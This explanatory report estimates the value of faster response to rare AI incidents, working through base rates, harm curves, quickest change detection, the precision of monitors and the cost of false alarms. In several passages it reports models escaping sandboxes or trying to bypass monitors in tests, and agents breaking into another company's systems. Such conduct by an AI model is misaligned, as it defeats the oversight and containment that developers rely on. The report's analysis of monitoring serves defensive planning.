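# Estimating the value of faster response to rare AI incidents when base rates are unknown

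## The estimation problem and its parts

The value of faster response to AI incidents is the harm that an organisation avoids by detecting and stopping them sooner, minus the cost of the extra speed. An ambulance service can estimate the equivalent figure from thousands of past calls. An AI developer, a regulator or a government's emergency planner must decide whether faster response is worth paying for without such records, because the incidents that would justify the largest spending have happened rarely or never.

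In an invented example, a developer can hire a duty team for $5 million a year to watch its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as browsing the web or running code) day and night. The team would cut the time between the start of an incident and its containment from 72 hours to 12. It may be a bargain if a very costly incident happens every five years, and a waste if one happens every two centuries. A developer that has gone three years without such an incident could easily be in either position.

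General arguments for preparedness support having some capacity to respond to AI incidents, but they don't establish whether $5 million is too much or too little. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues for building response capacity early because most early AI rules will rest on projections anyway, and waiting for full evidence is risky when safeguards take time to develop. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) draw on counter-terrorism and pandemic preparedness, where experts plan for threats without knowing their exact nature or timing. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the environment.

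### Incidents, near misses and rates

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. This definition condenses the one in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, which Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The harms they count are injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses separately, as "AI hazards".

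Definitions of an AI incident vary, and some include events that caused no harm. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes near-harms and unverified claims. The European Union's AI Act reserves "serious incident" for events that lead to grave harm, while a California law, SB 53, also covers a model evading its developer's control. A rate computed under one definition can't sensibly be multiplied by a harm estimate made under another, and the error can be enormous. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models took problematic steps, such as escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment) or trying to bypass monitors. Investigators knew of no real-world harm from most of them, so multiplying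 the number of episodes by the damage from a serious incident would give a meaningless result.

Exposure is the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "the opportunity for harm to occur". Its unit might be system-years, agent runs or miles driven. The base rate, written λ, is the expected number of incidents of a given kind per year or per unit of exposure. Multiplying the rate per unit of exposure by the exposure in a year gives the yearly rate. For example, at one incident per million agent runs, a company with two million runs a year should expect two incidents a year.

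But the conversion only works if the runs are alike. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs. Those runs were adversarial experiments with tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. The developer therefore can't estimate how often customers will see an escape by multiplying 1.5% by the number of ordinary customer sessions.

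### The stages of a response

Response time, T, runs from an incident's onset to its containment, the point at which it stops causing new harm. It begins with the detection delay, the time until somebody responsible notices the incident. Somebody with authority then has to judge whether the alarm is real and decide what to do, and engineers have to carry out the decision, for example by revoking an agent's passwords or shutting down its servers. Notification, which means telling the people affected and the authorities, can come before or after containment. Recovery, the repair of the damage, mostly comes after containment.

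*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a similar sequence of detection, verification, response and recovery, and matches it to the standard US government lifecycle for computer-security incidents. It divides the response into containment and "threat neutralization", because lifting the restrictions before removing the cause would let the incident resume. An estimate of T should allow for this, since the time to first containment is too short if the incident resumes when the servers come back.

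If each stage of a response begins as soon as the previous one ends, cutting an hour from any stage cuts an hour from the total. Real responses also include waits, so speeding up one stage helps only if the rest of the response is waiting on that stage. Suppose an agent starts copying customer records at noon on a Friday, and an engineer notices at noon on Sunday. The only executive authorised to shut the agent down can't be reached until Monday, and gives the order at 8 a.m. that day. Cutting off access takes another four hours. Better monitoring would catch the copying within four hours of its start, and an authorised officer on call would need four hours to check an alarm and give the order.

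| Measure in place | Detection | Decision | Containment | Response time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Sunday noon | Monday 8 a.m. | Monday noon | 72 hours | – |
| Monitoring only | Friday 4 p.m. | Monday 8 a.m. | Monday noon | 72 hours | 0 hours |
| Officer on call only | Sunday noon | Sunday 4 p.m. | Sunday 8 p.m. | 56 hours | 16 hours |
| Both (the duty team) | Friday 4 p.m. | Friday 8 p.m. | Friday midnight | 12 hours | 60 hours |

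Monitoring alone cuts the detection delay by 44 hours but saves no time overall, because the wait for the executive grows by the same amount. Adding the officer raises the saving to 60 hours, far more than the two measures save separately. The estimate should therefore use the time saved (Δ), shown in the last column, rather than the improvement in any single stage.

People who work on the problem disagree somewhat about what holds up the response to incidents. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that detection is lagging behind what AI systems can do, and that nobody can contain what they can't see. The 36 experts whose discussion The Future Society summarised also thought that incidents are discovered too late, but added that earlier detection is valuable only if it enables meaningful intervention, and that confusion about authority wastes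 critical time. These are opinions from a closed-door meeting, and no measurements support them. They do fit at least one case, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that signs were available well before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems.

A developer can also limit how long the decision stage lasts. OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. As a result, some false alarms, meaning alerts or interventions when no incident is under way, will stop legitimate work. Some incidents may also be too quick for any human decision. If an incident does all its damage in ten minutes, a duty team that contains it in 12 hours prevents no more damage than one that takes 72. Gruetzemacher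 proposes automatic circuit-breakers for such incidents, like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange.

### The basic equation

So the hours saved matter only through the harm they prevent. Write L(t) for the total harm an incident has caused if containment comes at time t. This is the harm curve, and its shape decides which hours are worth most. The avoided harm is the difference between the slower and the faster response, L(T) − L(T−Δ). In words, the yearly value of a measure is the number of incidents expected in a year, times the harm it is expected to avoid in each, minus its yearly cost. In symbols, with C for the cost and E for an average over the incidents that might occur:

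V = λ × E[L(T) − L(T−Δ)] − C

The first part comes from insurance. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) starts its account of AI catastrophe risk from the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a steady rate λ and each brings a loss of random size. If N is the number of events in a year and Z₁, Z₂, … are their losses, the year's total is Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N. If the size of the losses doesn't depend on the number of events, the expected total is λ × E[Z]. Each loss is L(T) under the slow response and L(T−Δ) under the fast one. Subtracting the fast response's expected total from the slow one's, and then subtracting the cost, gives the equation. It assumes that the measure leaves the number of incidents unchanged, so a duty team that also prevents some would be worth more than the equation implies.

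One team usually serves against several kinds of incident, each with its own rate and its own harm curve. The avoided harm is then a sum over the kinds, while the cost comes off once. For the duty team, with time in hours:

V = Σ λₖ × Eₖ[L(72) − L(12)] − $5 million

where k labels the kind of incident.

The developer can estimate some of these terms without having had a serious incident. The cost is in the budget. To measure the time saved, the developer can plant fake incidents and time the staff's response, or read the logs of minor incidents. Engineers can also test parts of the harm curve, for example by measuring how many records an agent could copy in an hour. These measurements apply to a serious incident only to the extent that it would unfold in the same way, which is an assumption people can examine.

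The base rate is harder to estimate, but part of it may be measurable, since an incident requires both a failure and a path from that failure to harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the probability of a failure from the probability that a failure leads to harm, and notes that developers can estimate the first from testing or from logs of failures caught before they took effect. Multiplying the two gives the probability of an incident. But nobody has observed how often failures lead to serious harm.

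The severity of the worst incidents is just as hard to estimate, and these incidents can dominate the average. If faster response avoids $100,000 of harm in each of 99 incidents and $1 billion in one other, the average is about $10.1 million per incident, and 99% of it comes from the largest incident. A developer that had seen only the other 99 would estimate the average at $100,000, about a hundred times too low, and would have no statistical reason to doubt it.

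### Why the record is thin

Waiting for more data, the most natural remedy, works poorly because AI systems change within months. A failure count from last year's model applies to this year's only if the two fail alike. Engineers can often reason from a machine's design instead, but Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why this approach is mostly unavailable for AI. Developers fit today's models to data rather than building them from parts they understand, so they have no design from which to predict behaviour. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from a lack of knowledge, though chance may also contribute.

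Use is growing as well. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count mixes up how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm, so a rising count could come from any of these. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares indices of usage and incidents and finds usage rising substantially faster, which would mean that the risk per use is falling. This would be a weak basis for a budget because the comparison has three annual data points and its incident index combines real harms, thwarted misuse and lawsuits. Even if the finding is right, the duty team's value depends on the number of incidents per year, λ, which rises by half if the risk per run halves while the number of runs triples.

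Data on exposure are mostly missing. Self-driving cars are an exception, because California keeps records of the miles they drive. For deepfakes, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses a proxy, the number of users who have starred the relevant software on the code-sharing site GitHub. Even with good exposure data, rare outcomes are hard to compare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that showing a difference in severe outcomes between driving systems takes hundreds of millions of miles.

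Public incident databases depend heavily on the news, and *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which draws on 1,901 incidents, cautions that they miss unreported events and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. Slow harms are the most likely to be missed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), on incidents involving children, observes that a growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. It also notes that one product can generate many incidents, which fits poorly with the compound Poisson model's assumption that events arrive independently.

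Companies have little reason to disclose incidents, since disclosure invites lawsuits, regulatory scrutiny and bad press. Mengesha and colleagues counted only three AI-specific reporting mandates as of May 2026: the EU's, California's and New York's, which is due to start in 2027. The two American mandates cover only a handful of developers and don't require reports to be published. Databases also tend to record the date an incident was reported rather than the date it began, which can be days or months earlier. Without the start date, it may be impossible to measure response time even for a well-documented harm.

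### Unknown rates and unimagined incidents

The worst harms have never happened, and developers can be ignorant about them in two ways. A developer may know that an agent could steal credentials and shut down a hospital's computers, but have no idea whether to expect this once in ten years or once in a thousand. Putting that range of rates into the equation produces a wide range of values for faster response. The equation cannot include an incident that nobody has thought of, because nobody can guess its rate or draw its harm curve.

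Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet observed, and those still unimagined. Economists use the term "Knightian uncertainty", after Frank Knight, when the possible events are known but their probabilities are not. Carpenter and colleagues borrow the term "radical uncertainty" for cases where the list of events is itself incomplete. They also warn of the "Lucretius problem", the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that could occur. Writing scenarios can move some incidents from the unimagined group to the imagined one, but no one can tell how many remain unimagined.

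Leaving a kind of incident out of the equation has the same effect as setting its rate to zero, which undervalues any measure that would have worked against it. This doesn't justify adding an arbitrary bonus for the unknown, because some unimagined incidents may be impossible to contain at any speed, and the duty team is worth nothing against those. But the omission undervalues some measures more than others. A team with the power to cut off any agent has a fair chance of being useful in an incident that nobody foresaw, while a filter built to catch one known method of data theft has almost none. A calculation that covers only the listed kinds of incident assigns both measures zero value against unforeseen ones.

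## How harm grows with time, and what earlier detection costs

The value of the duty team's 60 hours depends on the shape of the harm curve. Four simple shapes, each with its own formula for avoided harm, give very different values.

### Four harm curves

The simplest harm curve is a straight line. Suppose a faulty agent blocks a shop's orders, and the shop loses r dollars every hour until somebody fixes the fault. Then L(t) = r × t, and the avoided harm is

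rT − r(T−Δ) = r × Δ

The result doesn't depend on T, so an hour saved is worth the same whether the response used to take three days or three weeks. At $50,000 an hour, the 60 hours the duty team saves are worth $3 million per incident.

Harm grows exponentially when it feeds on itself, as when every machine that a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) takes over helps it to take over more. Write L₀ for the harm at the start and g for the growth rate per hour. Then L(t) = L₀·e^(gt), and the avoided harm is

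L₀·e^(gT) − L₀·e^(g(T−Δ)) = L₀·e^(gT)·(1 − e^(−gΔ))

The term before the bracket is the total harm under the slow response, and the bracket is the fraction of it that the faster response prevents. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by g. If harm starts at $0.1 million and doubles every 24 hours, it reaches $0.14 million by hour 12 and $0.8 million by hour 72, so the team saves about $0.66 million. If harm grows three times as fast, doubling every 8 hours, it reaches $0.28 million by hour 12 and $51.2 million by hour 72, so the team saves about $51 million, or 77 times as much.

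When harm grows exponentially, the first hours cut from the response time prevent the most harm. In the 24-hour case, cutting the response from 132 hours to 72 would save $3.7 million, more than five times as much as cutting it from 72 to 12. In the 8-hour case, cutting it from 72 hours to 64 would halve the harm, which is half of the total reduction the duty team could achieve. A developer facing this kind of incident might therefore do well to buy a cheap, partial improvement before an expensive one.

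Many harms run out of victims. An agent copying a customer database can't copy more records than the database contains, and it may take most of them early on. A common formula for this is L(t) = M·(1 − e^(−t/τ)), where M is the ceiling and τ, the time constant, is the time in which about 63% of the remaining harm occurs. The avoided harm is then

M·(e^(−(T−Δ)/τ) − e^(−T/τ))

With a ceiling of $10 million and a time constant of 6 hours, the incident has already done $8.65 million of harm by hour 12, and the team saves about $1.35 million. Unlike in the exponential case, nearly all of that saving comes from the last hours the team cuts, so a partial improvement is worth almost nothing. Getting from 72 hours to 64 would save less than $200, while getting from 12 hours to 6 would save a further $2.3 million.

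Outbreaks usually grow exponentially at first and then level off. *Internet Quarantine*, by Moore, Shannon and colleagues, models the Code-Red worm, which infected almost 360,000 computers in about fourteen hours in July 2001, with a standard equation from epidemiology, di/dt = β·i·(1 − i). Here i is the infected share of the vulnerable machines and β is the rate at which each infected machine reaches others. While i is small the worm grows exponentially, and as i approaches 1 it runs out of machines to infect. If the harm that doubles every 8 hours follows this equation and can't exceed $10 million, the duty team saves about $8.1 million instead of $51 million. So a developer who extrapolates an early growth rate over three days should check whether the harm would reach its limit before then.

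The same simulations show roughly how fast a response to a worm has to be. In an idealised network where every machine could block the worm as soon as it received a warning, a reaction within two hours kept a worm like Code-Red to 1% of the vulnerable machines. A worm that probed for new victims a hundred times as fast required a reaction within two minutes. Moore and colleagues also simulated incomplete blocking, with filters at the 100 best-connected internet providers, which covered 99.7% of the routes between networks with vulnerable machines. A worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still reached at least 18% of the machines, however quickly the filters came on. This violates the harm-curve formulas' assumption that harm stops at time T.

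Finally, some harm comes in a single irreversible loss, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a company's data. If S is the size of the loss, the avoided harm is

S × (the chance that the loss falls between T−Δ and T)

The duty team makes a difference only if the agent would delete the data between hour 12 and hour 72. The team would arrive too late to stop a deletion at hour 5, and even the slow response would prevent one at hour 100.

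To estimate that chance, the developer can use a hazard rate, the chance per hour that the loss happens now, given that it hasn't happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses hazard rates for a much larger irreversible loss, the loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, and the probability of the loss within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. By the same arithmetic, at a hazard of 0.01 an hour, the chance that the agent has deleted the data is 11% by hour 12 and 51% by hour 72, so there is a 40% chance that the deletion happens between those times. If the data are worth $10 million, the team saves $4 million per incident on average.

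Speed is most valuable when the hazard is moderate. The team's average saving peaks at about $5.8 million when the hazard is roughly 0.03 an hour, at which an unchecked agent would take a day or two to carry out the deletion. At 0.5 an hour, the deletion nearly always happens before hour 12, and the saving falls to about $25,000. At 0.0001 an hour, it rarely happens even by hour 72, and the saving is about $60,000.

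A developer who isn't sure how fast harm would grow should calculate the saving for each plausible growth rate and then average the savings. Averaging the growth rates or doubling times first gives a very different answer. If the doubling time is equally likely to be 8 or 24 hours, the savings are $51 million and $0.66 million, for an expected saving of about $26 million. Using the middle value of 16 hours gives only $2.1 million, because nearly all of the expected saving comes from the fast case. Harm can also vary widely by chance, even when the mechanism is the same each time. In Moore and colleagues' simulations of Code-Red, the worm infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but the 95th percentile was 80%.

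### Ranking measures without a base rate

The base rate multiplies the avoided harm in the basic equation, and this has a useful consequence. Suppose two measures cost the same, C, and act against the same kind of incident. One avoids harm A per incident on average and the other avoids B. Their yearly values are λA − C and λB − C, and the difference between them is

(λA − C) − (λB − C) = λ(A − B)

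If A is larger than B, this is positive for any λ above zero, so the developer can tell which measure is better without knowing whether the incident happens once a year or once a century.

Suppose the developer could spend the same $5 million a year on an automatic cut-off instead of the duty team. The cut-off stops half of all incidents within an hour but misses the other half, which still take 72 hours to contain. The average savings per incident, in millions of dollars, would be:

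| Harm curve | Duty team | Automatic cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, $50,000 an hour | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Exponential, doubling every 24 hours | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Exponential, doubling every 8 hours | 51 | 26 |
| Saturating, $10 million ceiling, 6-hour time constant | 1.35 | 4.2 |

The team does better on the linear and exponential curves because it never lets an incident run for three days. The cut-off does better on the saturating curve, where most of the harm is done by the time the team has finished. A developer choosing between the two should therefore first investigate how the harm would grow over time, and can estimate λ later.

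This comparison only shows which measure is better. Whether to buy either one depends on the incident rate, λ, because both lose money if the incident is rare enough. The choice between them also depends on λ if their costs differ. If the better measure costs $1 million more a year, the extra spending pays for itself only if λ(A − B) is at least $1 million a year.

The cancellation also fails when the measures act against different kinds of incident, since each kind has its own rate. Suppose one measure saves $3 million per outage and another, at the same price, saves $51 million per worm. Their values differ by λ₁ × $3 million − λ₂ × $51 million, where λ₁ is the rate of outages and λ₂ the rate of worms, so the measure against outages is better only if outages are more than 17 times as common as worms. A developer can sometimes estimate this ratio more confidently than either rate, for example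 when both incidents would begin with the same failure but a worm would need several further things to go wrong.

If two measures cost the same and one avoids more harm in every kind of incident, that one ranks higher whatever the rates are. But measures often work better against some kinds of incident than others, and unforeseen incidents, which the equation omits, could still reverse the ranking.

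### Trading delay against false alarms

All of these calculations take the response time as given. More sensitive monitoring can shorten it by detecting incidents earlier, but it also produces more false alarms.

Earlier detection doesn't reduce harm if the alert then waits for an absent executive, as in the example of the copied customer records. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether an organisation should deploy an AI system. The method includes checking whether a monitor is fast enough for a named person to act before the harm exceeds a set tolerance. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) proposes the time from detection to containment as one criterion for judging AI in critical infrastructure. That criterion leaves out the detection delay, so an operator could do well on it even if incidents went unnoticed for days.

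Statisticians have studied the trade-off between delay and false alarms since the 1950s, as "quickest change detection". A monitor watches a stream of observations, such as the number of files an agent opens each hour. At some unknown moment the pattern changes, and the monitor has to raise an alarm soon afterwards without raising too many beforehand. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with random numbers whose average shifts from 0 to 0.1 after the 500th observation. The shift is too small relative to the noise to see on a graph. A standard procedure called CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum") detected it 60 observations after it happened. With a lower alarm threshold, CUSUM would have detected the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

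CUSUM keeps a running score. It divides how likely each new observation would be after the change by how likely it would be before, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to the score. Normal observations lower the score on average, but it can't fall below zero. After the change, observations tend to raise the score, and CUSUM triggers an alarm when it crosses the threshold. Many weak signs can therefore add up to an alarm even if no single observation looks suspicious.

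One way to set the threshold is to use Albert Shiryaev's formulation of the problem, which treats the time of the change as random and starts from a prior, a probability distribution for when the change will occur. The prior usually gives the change the same small chance, ρ, of happening at each time step if it hasn't happened already. The monitor updates the probability that the change has happened and sounds the alarm when that probability is high enough. This minimises the average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. But if the change is the start of an incident, ρ is the base rate per time step, so a developer who doesn't know the base rate can't set ρ.

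Gary Lorden published an alternative in 1971 that needs no prior. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains that it treats the moment of the change as an unknown number, which need not be random. The method sets a minimum for the average time between false alarms, then minimises the worst-case expected delay over every possible moment for the change and every possible run of observations before it. Lorden proved that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare, and later work showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal. Xie and colleagues consider this worst case pessimistic and describe a milder one by Moshe Pollak, which does not assume the worst about earlier observations. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Pollak also found that letting ρ shrink towards zero in Shiryaev's solution gives a near-optimal procedure, which makes this procedure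 a natural candidate for very rare incidents.

The theory also gives an approximate formula for the delay. If γ is the average number of observations between false alarms, and I is the average information that each observation carries about the change, then the shortest achievable delay, in observations, is about

ln γ / I

Here I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different the observations look before and after the change. The reasoning is that the monitor must gather ln γ units of evidence before sounding the alarm, and it gathers I units per observation.

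Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. Suppose the duty team's monitor takes one reading an hour and has to detect a data theft within four hours, with one false alarm a month. A month has about 720 hours, and ln 720 is 6.6, so each of the four readings must carry about 1.6 units of information. For normally distributed readings, the theft would have to raise the average by about 1.8 standard deviations. With the same readings, the team could cut false alarms to one a year by accepting a delay of about five and a half hours. Subtler incidents add more delay. A theft that shifts the average by half as much takes four times as long to detect, because each reading carries a quarter of the information.

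Lorden's method doesn't remove the base rate altogether, because somebody still has to choose γ. Let k be the cost of a false alarm and c the harm done during each observation of delay, and suppose harm grows linearly. If λ is the rate of incidents per observation, the expected cost per observation is

k/γ + λ × c × (ln γ)/I

This is lowest when γ = kI/(λc). A developer who thinks incidents are ten times rarer should therefore allow a tenth as many false alarms. For the hourly monitor, this adds only about 1.4 hours to the delay, so a tenfold error in λ changes the ideal detection time little. The error would matter more if harm grew exponentially, because each extra hour would add more harm than the one before.

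Real monitors fall well short of the theoretical limit. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to language models that start making things up partway through an answer. At a rate of one false alarm per 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models write), the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. Allowing for the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the detectors' scores, which used less than a quarter of the information available in the data. A developer who plans for the theoretical delay may underestimate the real one by a factor of ten or more.

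Slow deterioration is also hard to detect quickly. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested a monitor that supplements scarce human labels with labels from a second AI model. The true risk of a question-answering system exceeded its permitted level at step 280, and the monitor raised an alarm at around step 500. Without the extra labels, the alarm came at around step 530, so the labels shortened the delay from about 250 steps to about 220.

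Both CUSUM and the delay formula also require normal behaviour to be stable, which it isn't always in AI systems. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a deployed system can drift when its model, tools, information sources or user feedback change. Some of these changes are harmless updates, but a monitor may still flag them as incidents.

For an agent that might delete a database in one step, the average detection delay is arguably the wrong thing to minimize. An older method, the Shewhart chart, tests each observation on its own. It usually detects small, lasting changes more slowly than CUSUM, but Xie and colleagues note that it has the best chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs.

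### When most alerts are false

Change detection measures false alarms by the time between them. When a monitor checks many separate sessions, staff instead notice how many of their alerts are real, and for rare incidents usually very few are.

If a developer runs a million agent sessions and 2 in every 100,000 contain a true incident, there are 20 incidents to find. A monitor with a sensitivity of 90% flags 18 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,980 harmless sessions. Staff then receive about 1,018 alerts, and fewer than one in 50 is real.

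In general, if π is the share of sessions with an incident, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are true is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

This share is the monitor's precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors for language models, calculates precision the same way, using a realistic base rate because test sets contain far more bad cases than real use does. Perfect sensitivity would add only two true alerts to the 18 and leave precision at about 2%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current level would raise precision to 15%. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could flag no more than about 2 harmless sessions in 100,000.

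The rate of 2 in 100,000 comes from Axelsson, who imagined a small computer network that produces a million log records a day in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Two intrusions a day would leave traces in about 20 of those records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. Axelsson didn't expect the problem to get easier, because faster computers produce more harmless records while intrusions are unlikely to increase at the same pace. Harmless records could likewise grow faster than incidents as companies run more AI agents.

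A monitor can score well in tests and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined detectors including one that scored 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When 2% of runs were attacks, this detector raised 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only about one alert in 250 would be true. Precision, the share of alerts that are true, also depended on the kind of harmless runs in the test. At the 2% attack rate, it was 12% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 4% when they all resembled attacks, so a developer can't rely on a vendor's precision figure without knowing what the vendor tested against.

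*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured when monitors raise an alarm as well as whether they do. It tested them on step-by-step records of coding agents, some of which turn to harmful actions partway through. A monitor with 847 fixed rules flagged 86% of the harmful runs. But in only 23% of the runs it flagged did the alarm come within three steps of the first harmful action, about what random timing would achieve. Most of its alarms came earlier, while the agent was still doing harmless work. A language model acting as the monitor flagged 95% of the harmful runs, 89% of them within three steps of the first harmful action, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the clean runs.

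Those results come from records that AI models generated, which are tidier than real logs. At the study's assumed rate of 8.1% harmful runs, 60% of the language model's alerts would be true. If only 2 runs in 100,000 were harmful and nothing else changed, the formula gives about one true alert in 2,900. A monitor with excellent timing can therefore still be unusable by itself for rare incidents.

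Filtering in stages can greatly reduce the number of alerts that analysts must review. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a system that processed 422,509 computer events a day. Fast detectors reduced these to 4,732 signals, and further software combined the signals into 85 alerts for a language model to examine, while 21 rare and severe signals skipped that step. Human analysts received 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which only two or three were false. The language model added between one and six seconds per alert and cost less than a dollar a day. However, the test lasted only two days, and the low number of false alerts doesn't show what the filters missed. In a separate experiment in the same study, one method of combining signals found only 62% of what it should have found, and less when data arrived late. Still, the result suggests that developers can bring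 false alerts below 1,000 per million sessions.

They can also estimate the number of false alarms without knowing the base rate. Nearly all sessions are harmless, so the million sessions would produce about 1,000 false alarms whether they contained 20 incidents or two. A developer could run a new monitor silently on last month's sessions and count the alerts. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, instead derives an upper limit on the chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, though it assumes that normal behaviour is stable. The share of alerts that are true is much harder to predict because it depends on the base rate.

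### What false alarms cost

Every false alarm takes staff time. If each check takes half an hour, the 1,018 alerts take 509 hours. That is about a quarter of one person's job for a developer that runs a million sessions a year, but a developer that runs a million a day would need 21 people on duty at all times. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends setting the alarm threshold by the number of alerts that staff can handle. Its detector had a precision of at least 97% on a test set in which 87% of runs were failures, but precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

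Acting on a false alarm costs more than checking it, because the developer stops a system that was working properly. Customers lose the service, and an agent halted halfway through a task may leave a mess behind. These losses belong in the basic equation next to the budget. If a developer has n false alarms a year and each costs k on average, the value of the measure becomes

V = λ × E[L(T) − L(T−Δ)] − C − n × k

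With 1,000 false alarms a year at $5,000 each, the last term is $5 million, as much as the duty team costs. Under a rule like OpenAI's 30-minute limit, k rises when staff are overloaded, because more false alarms end in a shutdown.

A less visible drawback is that people stop believing the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security but drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These studies suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system well before half of its alarms were false. An attacker can exploit this by striking during busy periods, when staff are used to false alarms. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that responding to every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response. For an AI incident,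 any such wait would count towards the response time.

A backlog of alerts can use up the hours that better detection gained, even when staff are conscientious. Suppose the duty team can check 50 alerts a day, and a more sensitive monitor sends it 60. After ten days, 100 alerts are waiting. If the team checks them in order, a new alert waits two days, which removes 48 of the 60 hours the monitor was supposed to save.

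## Choosing a measure of harm

A developer could draw a harm curve in dollars, deaths, infected computers or hours of lost service. The unit, called the harm metric, affects how soon anyone can tell whether faster response is working. It can also reverse the ranking of two interventions that cost the same.

### What the common metrics capture

AI incidents cause many kinds of harm, and no single unit fits them all. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as injury to health, and a company's financial and reputational losses as harm to property. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* adds that harms differ in scale and reversibility.

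| Metric | What it captures | When it is known | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The gravest physical harm | Days after an accident, sometimes years after a slow harm | Injuries and illness |
| Disability-adjusted life-years | Early death and ill health on one scale | Months or years, once illnesses have run their course | Losses unrelated to health |
| Money | Damage, lost business, repairs, legal costs | Days for repairs, years for lawsuits | Harm with no agreed price |
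| People or systems affected | How far the incident spread | Often hours, from logs | How badly it affected each one |
| Hours of lost service | How long customers went without | As it happens | Harm done while the system keeps running |
| Severity level | Mixed harms, including some with no natural unit | Hours, by judgement | The size of the gap between levels |

A disability-adjusted life-year is one lost year of healthy life. Analysts multiply the years people live with an illness by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. Suppose a chatbot's medical advice kills someone who would have lived another 40 years, and leaves ten others ill for six months with a weight of 0.2. The total is 40 + 10 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 41 disability-adjusted life-years. The weights are judgements, and a death at 80 counts for much less than a death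 at 20, which many people think is unfair.

Money can measure more kinds of harm, but only if someone records the losses. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) describes a framework for US financial firms that records each incident's type, cause and impact, along with details such as the kind of AI involved, and separates direct costs from indirect ones. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* lists the five types of incident as breakdowns in operations, bad advice to decision-makers, abnormal trading, fraud or other misuse, and breaches of privacy or compliance rules. The researchers found no explicit mention of an AI incident in the companies' filings with the US securities regulator, so firms would have to supply the figures themselves. As of March 2026, they hadn't tested the framework with people in the industry.

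Oxford Economics, a consultancy, published the full framework in *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* (2026). It labels the paper a consulting report in partnership with HCLTech, a technology company that sells AI services to financial firms. Neither company says in its announcement who paid for the report, but the label suggests that HCLTech did. HCLTech could gain if banks worry more about AI incidents.

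For valuing speed, the more useful division is between costs that grow with an incident's duration and costs that don't. If a company will pay $2 million in legal fees whether an incident lasts 12 hours or 72, the fees appear in both L(T) and L(T−Δ) and cancel out. Counting an incident's full cost as avoided harm can therefore overstate the value of a faster response.

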